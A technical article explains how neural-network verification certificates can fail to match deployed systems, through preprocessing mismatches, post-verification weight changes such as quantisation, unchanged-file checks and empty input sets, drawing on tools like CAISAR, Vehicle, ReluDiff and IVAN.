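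The converted limits match those in *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR platform, which sends one specification to several verifiers. If an engineer converts the inputs but leaves the output limit at 1,500, the query permits scores of up to 1,500 × 373.94992 + 7.51888, or about 561,000 in the original units. A certificate for that query would provide almost no evidence that the network meets the requirement. If the engineer instead leaves the inputs in feet, Z contains points that the normalised program never produces, or no points at all if the query also enforces the network's normal input range.

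Even a correct conversion can leave part of X uncovered. The requirement has no upper limit on distance, but the tutorial's query stops at 0.67986, which corresponds to 60,760 feet, the largest distance in the training range. At 70,000 feet the normalised distance is 0.833, outside Z. The certificate covers this case only if the deployed program caps distances at 60,760 feet before normalising them. The file format stores the minimum and maximum of each input so that programs can do this, but a program might not use them.

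The conversion can also introduce rounding errors. The tutorial stores the lower limit of 0.45 as the nearest float64 number, which is slightly larger, so the query leaves out an own speed of exactly 1,145 feet per second. The gap is only about 10⁻¹⁴ feet per second wide, but rounding the limits outward would close it.

### Which steps a verifier can encode

A verifier can encode *normalisation* exactly. Let the first layer compute Wz + b, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/σ, so that z = D(x − μ). Then

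Wz + b = (WD)x + (b − WDμ)

A developer can therefore replace W with WD and b with b − WDμ, drop the normalisation step and state the query in raw units. The function stays the same in real arithmetic, but the folded version rounds differently in floating point. If a convolutional layer pads the normalised image with zeros, the folded layer has to pad the raw image with μ, because a raw value of μ normalises to zero. Swapping colour channels or rotating an image by 90 degrees only reorders the inputs, so a verifier can encode these steps exactly too.

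*Clipping* a value to the interval from l to h is also exact, because two ReLUs reproduce it:

clip(x) = l + ReLU(x − l) − ReLU(x − h)

Leaving out a preprocessing step can make the input set Z contain the wrong values. For distances from 70,000 to 80,000 feet, normalisation alone gives values from about 0.83 to 1.00. A program that clips the distance before normalising it sends the network 0.67986 for all of these distances, so a certificate for the interval from 0.83 to 1.00 does not cover the value the network receives.

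*Resizing* is linear for the common methods if the image dimensions are fixed. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, so a verifier can treat resizing as an additional layer. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in area averaging or bilinear resizing, a change of at most ε in every old pixel changes each new pixel by at most ε. The verifier can then use the same ε for the resized image, as long as Z is centred on the image that the deployed method produces. Another method may give a very different centre. For example, averaging turns fine black and white stripes grey, but keeping only every second pixel may turn them solid black.

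Bicubic resizing can magnify changes because some of its weights are negative. In one common version, a new pixel halfway between old ones has weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. Their absolute values add up to 1.25 in one direction and about 1.56 in two, so changes of 8/255 in the old pixels can change the new one by 12.5/255. If a query keeps ε at 8/255 after this step, its Z is too small.

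Cropping at fixed coordinates selects some of the raw image's pixels. If another program, such as a face detector, chooses the crop, a small change in the raw image can move the crop and alter every network input. The proof then has to cover every crop the detector could choose.

In an image-scaling attack, someone alters a large image so that it looks unchanged at full size but becomes a different image when the program shrinks it. Suppose the program reduces width and height by a factor of four, keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels, about 6% of the total, determines the entire network input. The changed pixels may differ greatly from the originals, so a set X that limits the change in every pixel does not cover this attack. If the owner instead wants X to cover every image that looks the same to a person, g(X) can contain almost any small image,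 and no useful Z contains g(X). Averaging each block makes the attack much harder, because changing one pixel in 16 moves the average by at most a sixteenth of the full range.

*Rounding to 8 bits* replaces each pixel value with the nearest multiple of 1/255. This function has jumps, so encoding it exactly requires integer variables. Widening each interval by 0.5/255, the most that rounding can move a value, takes less computation. If X describes light measurements before rounding and ε is 2/255, Z has to allow 2.5/255. If X already consists of 8-bit images and nothing rounds them again, no widening is necessary.

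A similar choice arises for other discrete inputs, such as Cordeiro and colleagues' example of a yes/no input encoded as 0 or 1. A query can list the two values, but each input handled this way greatly increases the computation needed for verification. Most authors therefore allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. A certificate for the interval covers both valid values, but a counterexample at 0.97 represents neither yes nor no.

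*JPEG decoding* is harder to cover because compression discards information. A JPEG file stores each 8 × 8 block of a grey image as 64 coefficients, each rounded to a multiple of a step size. Once the program has read the coefficients, it decodes them by multiplication, a linear transformation, clipping and rounding, all of which a verifier can encode or bound. But the owner may want the certificate to cover images as they were before compression. With a step size of 16, each coefficient can be off by up to 8, and the standard bound on the resulting error in one pixel is 8 × √64 = 64 brightness levels out of 255. A verifier is unlikely to prove robustness to changes that large. The developer can avoid this problem by starting from the decoded image, but the certificate then covers only the decoder's output. Decoders can also differ slightly, so the developer has to use the deployed one.

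*Tokenisation* splits text into numbered units, for which a small continuous change has no useful meaning. The safeNLP benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) avoids this difficulty by verifying only a later step. A language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the vector. The verifier proves properties of this small network over boxes in the 30-dimensional space. A box covers all rewordings of a sentence only if it contains all their vectors, which is again the condition that g(X) lies inside Z. For a finite list of rewordings, a developer can compute every vector and check. The certificate covers a rewording outside the list only if its vector also falls inside the box.

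*Output rescaling* is exact when it consists of multiplication and addition, as in ACAS Xu. Multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant does not change which score is highest or lowest. If the query leaves this step out, properties about the chosen class therefore remain valid, but thresholds such as 1,500 no longer apply to the network's scores.

### How much preprocessing errors matter in practice

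Tests on phones show that ordinary deployment mistakes can have large effects. For *ML-EXRAY*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) asked engineers who ship machine-learning products which deployment errors were common and hard to detect. They then introduced such errors one at a time into image classifiers running on Android phones, using photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset.

| Error in preprocessing | Loss of accuracy |
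|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Wrong order of colour channels | 7–19% |
| Wrong normalisation range | up to 20% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The effects differed for other tasks. Wrong channel order or normalisation lowered the accuracy score of object detectors by up to 4%, while a different resizing method changed it by only 0.1%. Wrong normalisation badly degraded speech recognition, but the effects on image segmentation and text classification were smaller.

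These mistakes may not produce an error message. One popular classifier expects values from −1 to 1 and another expects 0 to 1, but both accept either range. Qiu and colleagues attribute many mismatches to the handover from the people who train a model to those who build the app. The conversion often happens deep inside the training software, so the model's developers may not know to tell the app's developers about it.

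Using the wrong input range affects a certificate more than the loss of accuracy suggests. Suppose a developer has certified an image for pixel changes of up to 8/255, and the network expects values from −1 to 1. The permitted change is about 0.063 on that scale. If the app supplies values from 0 to 1 instead, a black pixel arrives as 0 rather than −1, an error about 16 times the permitted change. The network may still classify the washed-out image correctly, but the input lies outside Z, so the certificate does not apply. Even a resizing error that hardly affects accuracy can change individual pixels by more than ε.

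The experiment measured how much damage each error does but not how many deployed apps contain it. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a study by Cidon and colleagues that found a 6% difference in accuracy across a whole image-recognition pipeline, but that figure combines several causes, including camera noise and image processing. Both studies show that preprocessing can matter a great deal, but they are about five years old and do not give error rates for current systems.

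### Adding preprocessing to the network

One way to avoid manual conversion is to include g and u in the network that the verifier analyses. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this automatically. The user writes the requirement in the original units and defines normalisation and output rescaling in the same specification. CAISAR translates the normalisation and rescaling into ONNX operators and inserts them before and after the original network. The resulting network for ACAS Xu takes inputs in feet and feet per second and returns scores in the original units, so the query can use 55,947.691 and 1,500 directly.

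The researchers tested four verifiers on the ten ACAS Xu properties, first with the usual normalised queries and then with the edited networks. An "answer" in the table is either a proof or a counterexample.

| Verifier | Answers, normalised | Answers, original units | Remaining cases in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | 10 failures |
| maraboupy (Python interface to Marabou) | 8, of which 1 wrong | 4, all wrong | 6 timeouts |
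| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 10 | 7 | 3 crashes |

The edited networks describe the same requirements but were much harder for most of the tools to verify. Marabou failed because it does not support the operator that joins the separate inputs into a vector. PyRAT proved property 10 in 13 seconds in its normalised form but timed out after about four minutes in the original units. Alberti and colleagues explain that CAISAR splits the inputs into individual values, whereas verifiers work most efficiently on large arrays. nnenum crashed because of a known bug in its ONNX reader.

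All of maraboupy's wrong answers were counterexamples to properties that hold, so running the network on them would expose the mistake. For property 10, maraboupy also contradicted Marabou on the normalised query. The researchers suspect a precision mismatch there, because CAISAR writes its specifications in float64 but the networks use float32.

If normalisation is the only preprocessing, folding its constants into the first layer would avoid the additional operators, but the developer would have to do the algebra correctly or use a tool. CAISAR's approach can also handle calculations that combine several networks, but it is limited to simple arithmetic because few verifiers support operators such as ONNX's conditional "if".

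### Translating the requirement instead

Vehicle, the specification language mentioned earlier for its check on network files, leaves the network as it is and rewrites the constraints. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a car that has to stay on a road 6 metres wide despite a crosswind. Its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, so a car on the road may produce readings from −3.25 to 3.25, measured from the centre line. A neural network receives the current reading p and the previous reading q, and returns a change in velocity v. The proof about the car's movement requires that for all such readings

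−1.25 < v + 2p − q < 1.25

The program normalises each reading by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The network inputs are therefore x₀ = (p + 4)/8 and x₁ = (q + 4)/8, and each lies between 0.09375 and 0.90625. To translate the rest of the requirement, Vehicle solves these equations for the original variables, which gives p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4, and substitutes the results:

2.75 < v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

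A violation can occur at either end, so Vehicle generates two queries for the verifier. A car expert could check the original requirement but would hardly recognise the translated one. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

Converting only the input intervals is not enough in this example, because the readings also appear in the output constraint. With the correct intervals but an unconverted constraint, −1.25 < v + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25, the verifier would prove a different property.

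*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) extends the method to specifications with several networks and to large inputs. Their program translated all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. The program handles only transformations that its algebraic solver can invert. Normalisation is easy to invert, but averaging several pixels into one is not, because the average does not determine the original values. If the solver cannot express a variable from the specification in terms of the network's variables, the translation stops with an error instead of producing an incomplete query.

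Keeping the network unchanged lets the verifier analyse the same file that the developer deploys. Daggitt and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that Vehicle's translation into verifier queries is sound. The proof assumes that networks compute with real numbers.

CAISAR and Vehicle both remove errors from the conversion, but neither checks the preprocessing code in the deployed app. If the specification contains the wrong mean, or contains the correct mean but the app uses a different one, the verifier can still return a valid certificate for a preprocessing function that the app does not run.

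### Comparing the two paths on recorded inputs

A developer can look for such differences by running the same raw inputs through both versions. ML-EXRay records intermediate values on the phone, replays the data through a reference pipeline on another computer, and compares the results step by step. A difference at the network's input points to preprocessing, while one that first appears at a later layer points to the network's execution. Developers can also add tests for particular mistakes, such as one that swaps the red and blue channels of the phone's data and checks whether the data then match the reference.

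In tests by Qiu and colleagues, basic recording added at most 3 milliseconds per image, and checking preprocessing took four lines of code. If app developers write the reference preprocessing without knowing how the training program prepared its data, they may make the same mistake in the app and the reference, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

To check a certificate, the developer should record the raw file or sensor reading, because a recording made after decoding or resizing cannot reveal errors in those steps. For each recorded input x in X, the developer can compare the deployed program's network input with the output of the specification's preprocessing function, and check whether the deployed value lies in Z. Small differences may come from rounding, and a proof over a slightly larger Z can allow for them. But the largest difference on the recorded inputs is not a bound for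 all of X. For example, an app may handle landscape photographs correctly but rotate portrait ones, and this error will not show up if the recorded inputs include no portrait photographs.

For a controller such as ACAS Xu, the deployed program can also check during use that every network input lies in Z, which takes only two comparisons per value. If the check passes, the certificate applies to that input however preprocessing produced it. The check does not show that the input matches the real situation. If the preprocessing code reads a distance in metres as feet, the result may still lie within the verified range, and the network will give an acceptable answer for the wrong distance.

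## Weight changes after verification

A certificate applies to one set of weights, but developers often change the weights after verification. They may store them with fewer bits so that the network fits on a phone, or train the network further on new data. The fourth premise, that the deployed weights are the verified weights, is then false, though the property may still hold, depending on the change.

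| Change | What happens to the network | Same function in real arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation folding | A rescaling layer disappears into the weights of a neighbouring layer | Yes |
| Conversion to another file format | A program translates the operators and copies the weights | Yes, if every translation is correct and every weight fits the new format exactly |
| Quantisation | Weights, and usually intermediate values, move to a coarse grid | Not in general |
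| Pruning | Some weights or whole neurons become zero | Not in general |
| Fine-tuning | Further training adjusts the weights | Not in general |
| Memory fault | One or more stored bits flip | Not in general |

Batch normalisation replaces a value z with c(z − m)/s + t, where training fixes the constants c, m, s and t. A developer can fold this step into the layer before it, and a certificate for the real-number model still holds. This works only if m and s are fixed. If someone leaves the layer in training mode, it computes m and s from each batch, so the result for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

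A weight change that alters the network's function can make the verified property false. In the two-input network from the first section, pruning h₁ gives a = 0.75 and b = 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the network picks class B. A memory fault can do far more damage, since flipping the highest exponent bit of the float32 number 0.75 turns it into about 2.6 × 10³⁸. An attacker may also cause such faults on purpose, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers this case.

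### How far rounding the weights can move a margin

A property can survive a change of weights if the margin is large enough. Take a linear classifier with 784 inputs between 0 and 1. Its margin is a constant plus the sum of each input times a margin weight, which is the difference between the two classes' weights for that input. Suppose a developer rounds every margin weight to the nearest multiple of 0.001. Each one moves by at most 0.0005, so the margin moves by at most

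784 × 0.0005 = 0.392

If a verifier has proved that the margin is at least 0.50 on the input set, it is still at least 0.108 after rounding, and the property holds. If the proven minimum is only 0.30, the margin could fall to −0.092, so the original proof does not establish the property for the rounded network.

This bound assumes that every weight moves as far as it can in the harmful direction. After rounding, the developer knows each change and can add up only the decreases. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, that total is about 0.098 on average, so a minimum margin of 0.30 would usually stay positive too. The bound is too small if the developer rounded each class's weights separately, because the difference between two classes' weights can then change by up to 0.001, which doubles the bound to 0.784.

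The calculation needs a lower bound on the margin, but a "verified" result establishes only that the margin is positive. A developer who plans to quantise the network can use the verifier to prove that the margin is above 0.392, instead of just above zero.

### Robustness at different bit widths

Deep networks are harder to analyse because a rounding error in one layer changes the inputs of the next. Quantised networks usually round these intermediate values as well as the weights. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives an example of an 8-bit grid with steps of 0.1 and a maximum of 24.5. On this grid, 3.75 is rounded to 3.8, an error of 0.05, while 30 is clipped to 24.5, an error of 5.5.

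A property that holds at one precision can fail at a higher one. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives an early example, which contains a chain of neurons that starts from 0.5, multiplies by 1.5, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by 1.5 again. After each step, the program cuts off any digits that do not fit.

| Step | Exact | 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
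|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Subtract from 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The final value falls and then rises as precision decreases. With one fractional bit, the first multiplication loses 0.25, and the subtraction turns this loss into a gain. If the decision boundary separates the two-bit result, 0.25, from the other two, the network can be robust with one and three fractional bits but not with two. Every weight in the chain is exact at all three precisions, so comparing the weights before and after quantisation would show no difference.

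Giacobbe and colleagues then measured how often the verdict for a real-number model also held for its quantised versions. They used an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and let each pixel change by one or two grey levels. They obtained a verdict at every precision for 244 test images, and the real-number model was robust on 223 of these. The last column below gives their percentages as counts.

| Bits | Accuracy on the 244 images | Of the 223 robust images, no longer robust after quantisation |
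|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 61 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 16 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 7 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 1 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 1 |

The original network was 94.7% accurate on these images, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the 6-bit version. Much of that version's loss of robustness is probably plain misclassification. The 8-bit version is more worrying, because it loses only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy but about 3% of the certificates are false for it. Robustness generally improves with more bits, but some images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. A fifth of the counterexamples found for the real-number model failed against the 10-bit network.

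A property of a network can change without a matching change in test error. The researchers also trained a network to predict students' maths scores and computed the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. The bound was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6.

Giacobbe and colleagues gave an SMT solver the exact integer operations of the quantised networks to get correct answers. They also regrouped each long sum into a balanced tree, which doesn't change the result in integer arithmetic. The median time per image ranged from 18 minutes at 6 bits to about nine hours at 10 bits. Without the regrouping, only the 6-bit queries finished within the 16-hour limit.

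*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude over earlier tools on robustness queries. It also proves that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is written in terms of bits. Researchers believe this makes it harder than verifying simple real-number networks, which is NP-complete. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) builds quantisation into training so that the finished network is easier to certify. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) looks for the lowest precision that preserves the network's top-ranked class.

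Some properties are guaranteed to hold if the weight change stays below a known threshold. In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) study networks that compute their output by iterating until the values settle at an equilibrium. They derive a check on the size of the weight change, and a quantised network that passes it still has exactly one equilibrium and converges to it. In their MNIST experiments, networks quantised after training diverged at 3 and 4 bits and converged at 5 and above, as predicted. Quantisation-aware training restored provable convergence at 4 bits. The check guarantees that the network settles near its original equilibrium, but a certificate about the predicted class also requires a large enough margin.

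### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification extends the approach from the linear example, bounding how far the margin can move, to deep networks. Given an original network f and a changed network f′, a verifier tries to prove that their outputs differ by less than a bound e for every x in X. If this holds for every score, the margin between two classes falls by less than 2e, so a certified minimum margin of 0.50 stays above 0.10 when e is 0.2.

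An ordinary verifier is poorly suited to comparing a network before and after a weight change, because it bounds each version separately and ignores the fact that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x for x between −1 and 1. The outputs lie between −2.1 and 2.1 and between −2 and 2, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude.

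Their tool, ReluDiff, instead pairs each neuron with its counterpart and tracks the difference between them. If a weight changes from w to w′ and the neuron's input from x to x′, the change in the product is

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, because ReLU(x′) − ReLU(x) always lies between 0 and x′ − x. If the final bound is still too loose, the tool splits the input set and tries again. To choose where to split, it compares the two networks' gradients to estimate which inputs affect the difference most.

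In a small example, ReluDiff compares a network with a version whose weights are all rounded to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately showed that their outputs differ by between −25.76 and 22.93. ReluDiff's first pass narrowed this range to between −0.53 and 6.81. Another test was to prove that a network gives the same output as an identical copy of itself. ReluDiff did this in less than a second, while the verifier ReluVal timed out after several hours and DeepPoly could not prove it.

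ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties on networks for ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, while no other tool proved more than 413. Paulsen and colleagues report that it was often 10 to 100 times faster. The two networks being compared must have the same structure, although a pruned connection can be kept as a weight of zero. ReluDiff also treats quantisation as a change to the weights alone, so it would find no difference in Giacobbe and colleagues' chain of neurons, where only the intermediate values change.

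A small difference between the original and new networks' outputs helps only if the developer knows the margin by which the original network satisfied the property. After a large weight change, such as one from extensive fine-tuning, the bound on that difference will usually exceed the margin even if the new network is just as robust. The developer then has to verify the new network.

### Reusing parts of the old proof

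A verifier can reuse work from the old network when checking the new one. Branch-and-bound verifiers spend much of their time finding a way to divide the problem, and a division that worked for the old weights often works for slightly different ones. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool based on this observation.

When a verifier splits on a ReLU, it creates one case where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is not. Further splits produce a tree, and the proof is complete once the verifier has proved the property in every final case. The tree records only which neurons were split, so it also divides the problem for any other network with the same architecture. When the weights change, IVAN starts from this tree and computes new bounds for each final case. If these bounds don't prove the property in a case, IVAN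 splits that case further.

In the IVAN paper's worked example, the original proof computed bounds for nine cases and split four of them. When the verifier starts from the finished tree, it needs to compute bounds only for the five cases that were not split. IVAN also removes splits that achieved little the first time, which reduces the number to three.

IVAN starts from the search tree of the old verification. Its average speed-up over a verifier that starts from scratch was 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu networks, with a maximum of 43 times. Ugare and colleagues prove that the old and new trees are identical for small enough weight changes. For larger changes, the old tree may be a poor starting point, but the answer remains as reliable as the underlying verifier because IVAN recomputes every bound. The result is a full certificate for the new weights,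 regardless of the size of the old margin.

IVAN saves time, but if the original proof took a day, verifying the changed network may still take ten hours. The developer must also have kept the tree from the original proof, because IVAN cannot work from the "verified" result alone. IVAN does not apply if the new network has different layers or neurons.

An earlier method, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe as proof transfer, reuses robustness proofs between similar networks, including different quantised versions of one network. Other methods reuse results across several queries about the same weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of neuron states that earlier queries have ruled out. A combination that is impossible with the old weights may be possible with new ones, so a verifier would have to prove each stored combination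 impossible again after an update. Splitting a proof by whether a ReLU's input is negative needs no such check, because the two cases cover every possibility whatever the weights.

Reusing proofs does not always save time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) tests a method that proves a result for a larger region once, then looks for queries that fall inside it. On one MNIST network, with simple interval bounds, the existing way of choosing these regions made verification only 1.02 times as fast, while the paper's improved version made it 1.40 times as fast. The paper reports that careless reuse can even slow verification down.

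### Guaranteeing the original network's classification

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen correct the quantised network while it runs. Before deployment, their system computes a threshold d for each class c. This threshold is an upper bound on the quantised network's margin over all inputs that it classifies as c and the original network classifies as something else. If the quantised network classifies an input as c with a margin above d, the original must classify it as c too.

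When the margin for an input is below the threshold, the system switches to a more precise version of the network. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network picks that class with a margin of 2. This is below the 8-bit threshold, and the 12-bit network's margin would probably be below its threshold too, so the system goes straight to the 16-bit network. If that network's margin is above its threshold, the system returns its answer. Otherwise, the system runs the original network.

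The corrected system therefore returns the same class as the original network for every input whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Any certificate that concerns only the predicted class carries over to the corrected system, whatever the input set, but a certificate about the scores, such as the ACAS Xu limit of 1,500, does not carry over.

The system computes the thresholds by encoding the original and quantised networks together as one mixed-integer program. An exact encoding of an 8-bit neuron would need a separate piece for each of its 256 levels, so the system instead allows the rounded value to lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded one. This can make the threshold larger than necessary, which increases computing time, but the guarantee still holds. The program also includes bounds on the difference between paired neurons, much as ReluDiff does. In a test on one credit-default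 network, leaving out both techniques made the thresholds about 12 times as large.

The next table shows averages over 12 combinations of dataset, network and quantisation scheme. The cost column compares the corrected system with the original float32 network.

| Lowest precision used | Test inputs above the threshold at that precision | Multiplication cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 54.7% | 4.27 times lower |
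| 12 bits | 90.4% | 3.62 times lower |
| 16 bits | 99.2% | 2.21 times lower |

The thresholds are very conservative at 8 bits. On MNIST, the 8-bit networks agreed with the originals on about 99% of test images, but the thresholds could guarantee agreement for only 7 to 15%. Because the system then sends most images to a second network, starting at 12 bits is more efficient on MNIST.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculated the amount of computation from the number of bits in each multiplication and did not measure running time or energy. A device also has to store every version of the network, including the original, so the method suits devices with limited power better than devices with limited memory. The networks they tested are small, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two convolutional layers, and computing the thresholds took about an hour or more on average.

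For devices that cannot hold the larger versions, the researchers propose an ensemble of up to four low-precision networks, each trained from a different random start. The system returns the first answer that passes the threshold for its network and warns the user if none does. However, an answer from the second network is guaranteed to match only the original version of that network, so a certificate for the first network does not cover it.

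A simulation with small ACAS Xu networks shows how disagreements can accumulate. It covered 10,000 encounters of 300 seconds each, with one decision per second. The corrected system followed the original network's path every time, while ordinary 8-bit networks deviated by 72,104 feet on average and 4-bit networks by 1,295,527 feet. The 4-bit figure is farther than the aircraft could plausibly fly in 300 seconds, so the measure probably sums the gaps over the whole flight. A different path is not necessarily dangerous. In the one encounter illustrated, the 8-bit path kept a safe distance, but the 4-bit path brought the aircraft within 500 feet of each other.

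The guarantee still depends on the first two premises. The researchers treat the original network's values as real numbers, so rounding in the float32 program could change the class it outputs for inputs very near a decision boundary. They also built their system on MIPVerify and the solver Gurobi, which Zombori and colleagues had shown to give wrong results on specially constructed networks. If a solver error made the threshold too low, the system would let wrong answers through without warning.

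### Checking that the network is the same

None of these methods is necessary if the network has not changed. Comparing the deployed network's hash with one recorded at verification time is a quick way to check this.

Vehicle stores the hash in a verification cache, called a proof cache in older versions of the manual. An index file lists the properties and gives the path and hash of the specification and of every network and dataset. The cache also holds the generated queries, a plan for combining their answers, the result for each property and any counterexamples. The `validate` command recomputes the hashes and reports an error if any have changed. This is much faster than verification, which can take hours or days, so a developer can run it after every change to a project.

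`validate` checks the files at their recorded locations, which means it checks the developer's copy, and it fails if a file has been moved or renamed. To check a deployed system, someone has to hash the file on the device and compare the result with the recorded hash.

Vehicle's warning about changes during verification is needed because the tool reads the network from disk repeatedly, and one property may need many queries. If a training script overwrites the file halfway through, the early answers apply to the old network and the later ones to the new network. Every query can then return "unsatisfiable" even though neither network satisfies the whole property. According to the older manual, the result "may not be sound" in that case. A developer can avoid the problem by verifying a read-only copy and comparing its hash before and after the run.

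A hash identifies a file's bytes rather than the function the network computes. Re-exporting a network can change its metadata, and therefore its hash, even if every weight stays the same. This false alarm wastes only time. It is more serious if the hash matches but the program does not compute the verified function. For example, large ONNX models can keep their weights in separate files, so a hash of the main file alone would not detect a change to the weights.

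Even when every file is accounted for, the program that loads the network may rewrite it without changing the hash of the file on disk. Inference compilers commonly fold batch normalisation, merge neighbouring operators and choose a different number format for the target hardware. Folding and merging preserve the function in real arithmetic if the compiler is correct, but converting the weights to float16 or 8-bit integers does not. A setting on the device may control that conversion.

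Some runtimes can save the rewritten network. The developer can then verify that version, or bound its difference from the original, and record its hash together with the compiler's version and settings. If the verifier does not support the compiler's merged operators, the developer can instead turn off the rewriting and accept slower inference. Memory faults can also change the weights after the program has loaded them. To detect these faults, the program has to rehash the weights in memory at intervals, and a fault can still affect any output produced before the next check.

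## Input sets that are empty or miss the relevant inputs

A "verified" result can be useless even if the verifier is sound and the arithmetic, preprocessing and weights all match the deployed system. The fifth premise is that the set of inputs covered by the proof is non-empty and contains the inputs that matter. If the set is empty, the result is vacuous, and if it misses relevant inputs, the guarantee is real but does not cover them.

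### Why every property holds on an empty set

The statement "for all x in X, P(f(x))" is false only if P(f(x)) is false for some x in X. If X is empty, there is no such x, so the statement is true for every property P and every network f. In the same way, it is true that all the passengers on an empty bus have tickets.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that a verifier checks only whether some input meets the input constraints and violates the property. If the input constraints contradict each other, no such input exists, so "unsatisfiable" is the correct answer. It is also correct under the formal definition that Roy and colleagues give for VNN-LIB 2.0.

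Suppose a network has one input x and one output y, and its owner wants y to be positive whenever x is at least 0.6 in magnitude. The right condition is x ≥ 0.6 *or* x ≤ −0.6. An engineer writes the two bounds as separate assertions, which the format joins with "and":

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.6))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

No number meets the first two constraints, x ≥ 0.6 and −x ≥ 0.6, because adding them gives 0 ≥ 1.2. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the user reads "verified: y > 0". If the engineer changes the last line to `(assert (> Y_0 0.0))`, the query tests the opposite property, y ≤ 0, and is unsatisfiable for the same reason. The verifier has now "verified" that the output is always positive and that it never is, using a proof that does not involve the network.

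Tools that do not check for such contradictions can give less predictable results. For the network y = 2x, a bound-propagation program that does not compare the two input limits would compute a "lower" bound of 1.2 and an "upper" bound of −1.2, and would verify both y > 0 and y ≤ 0. For y = 2x + 5, the bounds would be 6.2 and 3.8, so it would verify y > 0 but return "unknown" for y ≤ 0. An attack program that samples points between the two input limits might report a counterexample such as x = 0, which does not meet the constraints.

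### How an input set becomes empty

Swapped bounds often come from a change of sign. If a sensor reports angles to the right as positive, an intruder on the right might have an angle between 0.2 and 0.5. The matching range on the left is −0.5 to −0.2. An engineer who negates both numbers but leaves them in place gets "at least −0.2 and at most −0.5", which no angle satisfies.

Mixed units can leave a whole set of queries with empty input sets. A robustness query often requires each pixel to stay within ε of its value in the reference image and within the valid pixel range. Cordeiro and colleagues reproduce one such specification, in which valid values run from 0 to 1. If the dataset stores pixels from 0 to 255 and ε is 0.01, a pixel of 200 would have to be between 199.99 and 200.01 and also at most 1, which is impossible. The same happens for every image with a pixel above 1.01, so the verifier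 would report almost any ordinary dataset as 100% robust.

Linear constraints can contradict one another even if each looks reasonable. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, adding the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5 leaves no inputs. Comparing each variable's lower and upper limits would not reveal the mistake.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a query constrain values inside the network, such as the output of a hidden neuron. The weights determine which inputs, if any, meet such a constraint, so a query that requires a hidden neuron's output to be at least 0.5 may cover many inputs before retraining and none afterwards.

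Some sets contain real numbers but no input that the program can represent. Just above 1, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻²³ apart. The interval from 1 + 2⁻²⁵ to 1 + 2⁻²⁴ starts a quarter of the way from 1 to the next float32 number and ends halfway, so it contains no float32 number. In VNN-LIB 2.0, inputs range over the type declared for them, so these limits describe a non-empty set for "real" and an empty one for float32. A certificate for the real-number model over this interval is mathematically valid, but it covers no float32 input. Storing the limits as float32 numbers can also hide the problem. With rounding to nearest, both become 1, and the tool then verifies a single point outside the original interval.

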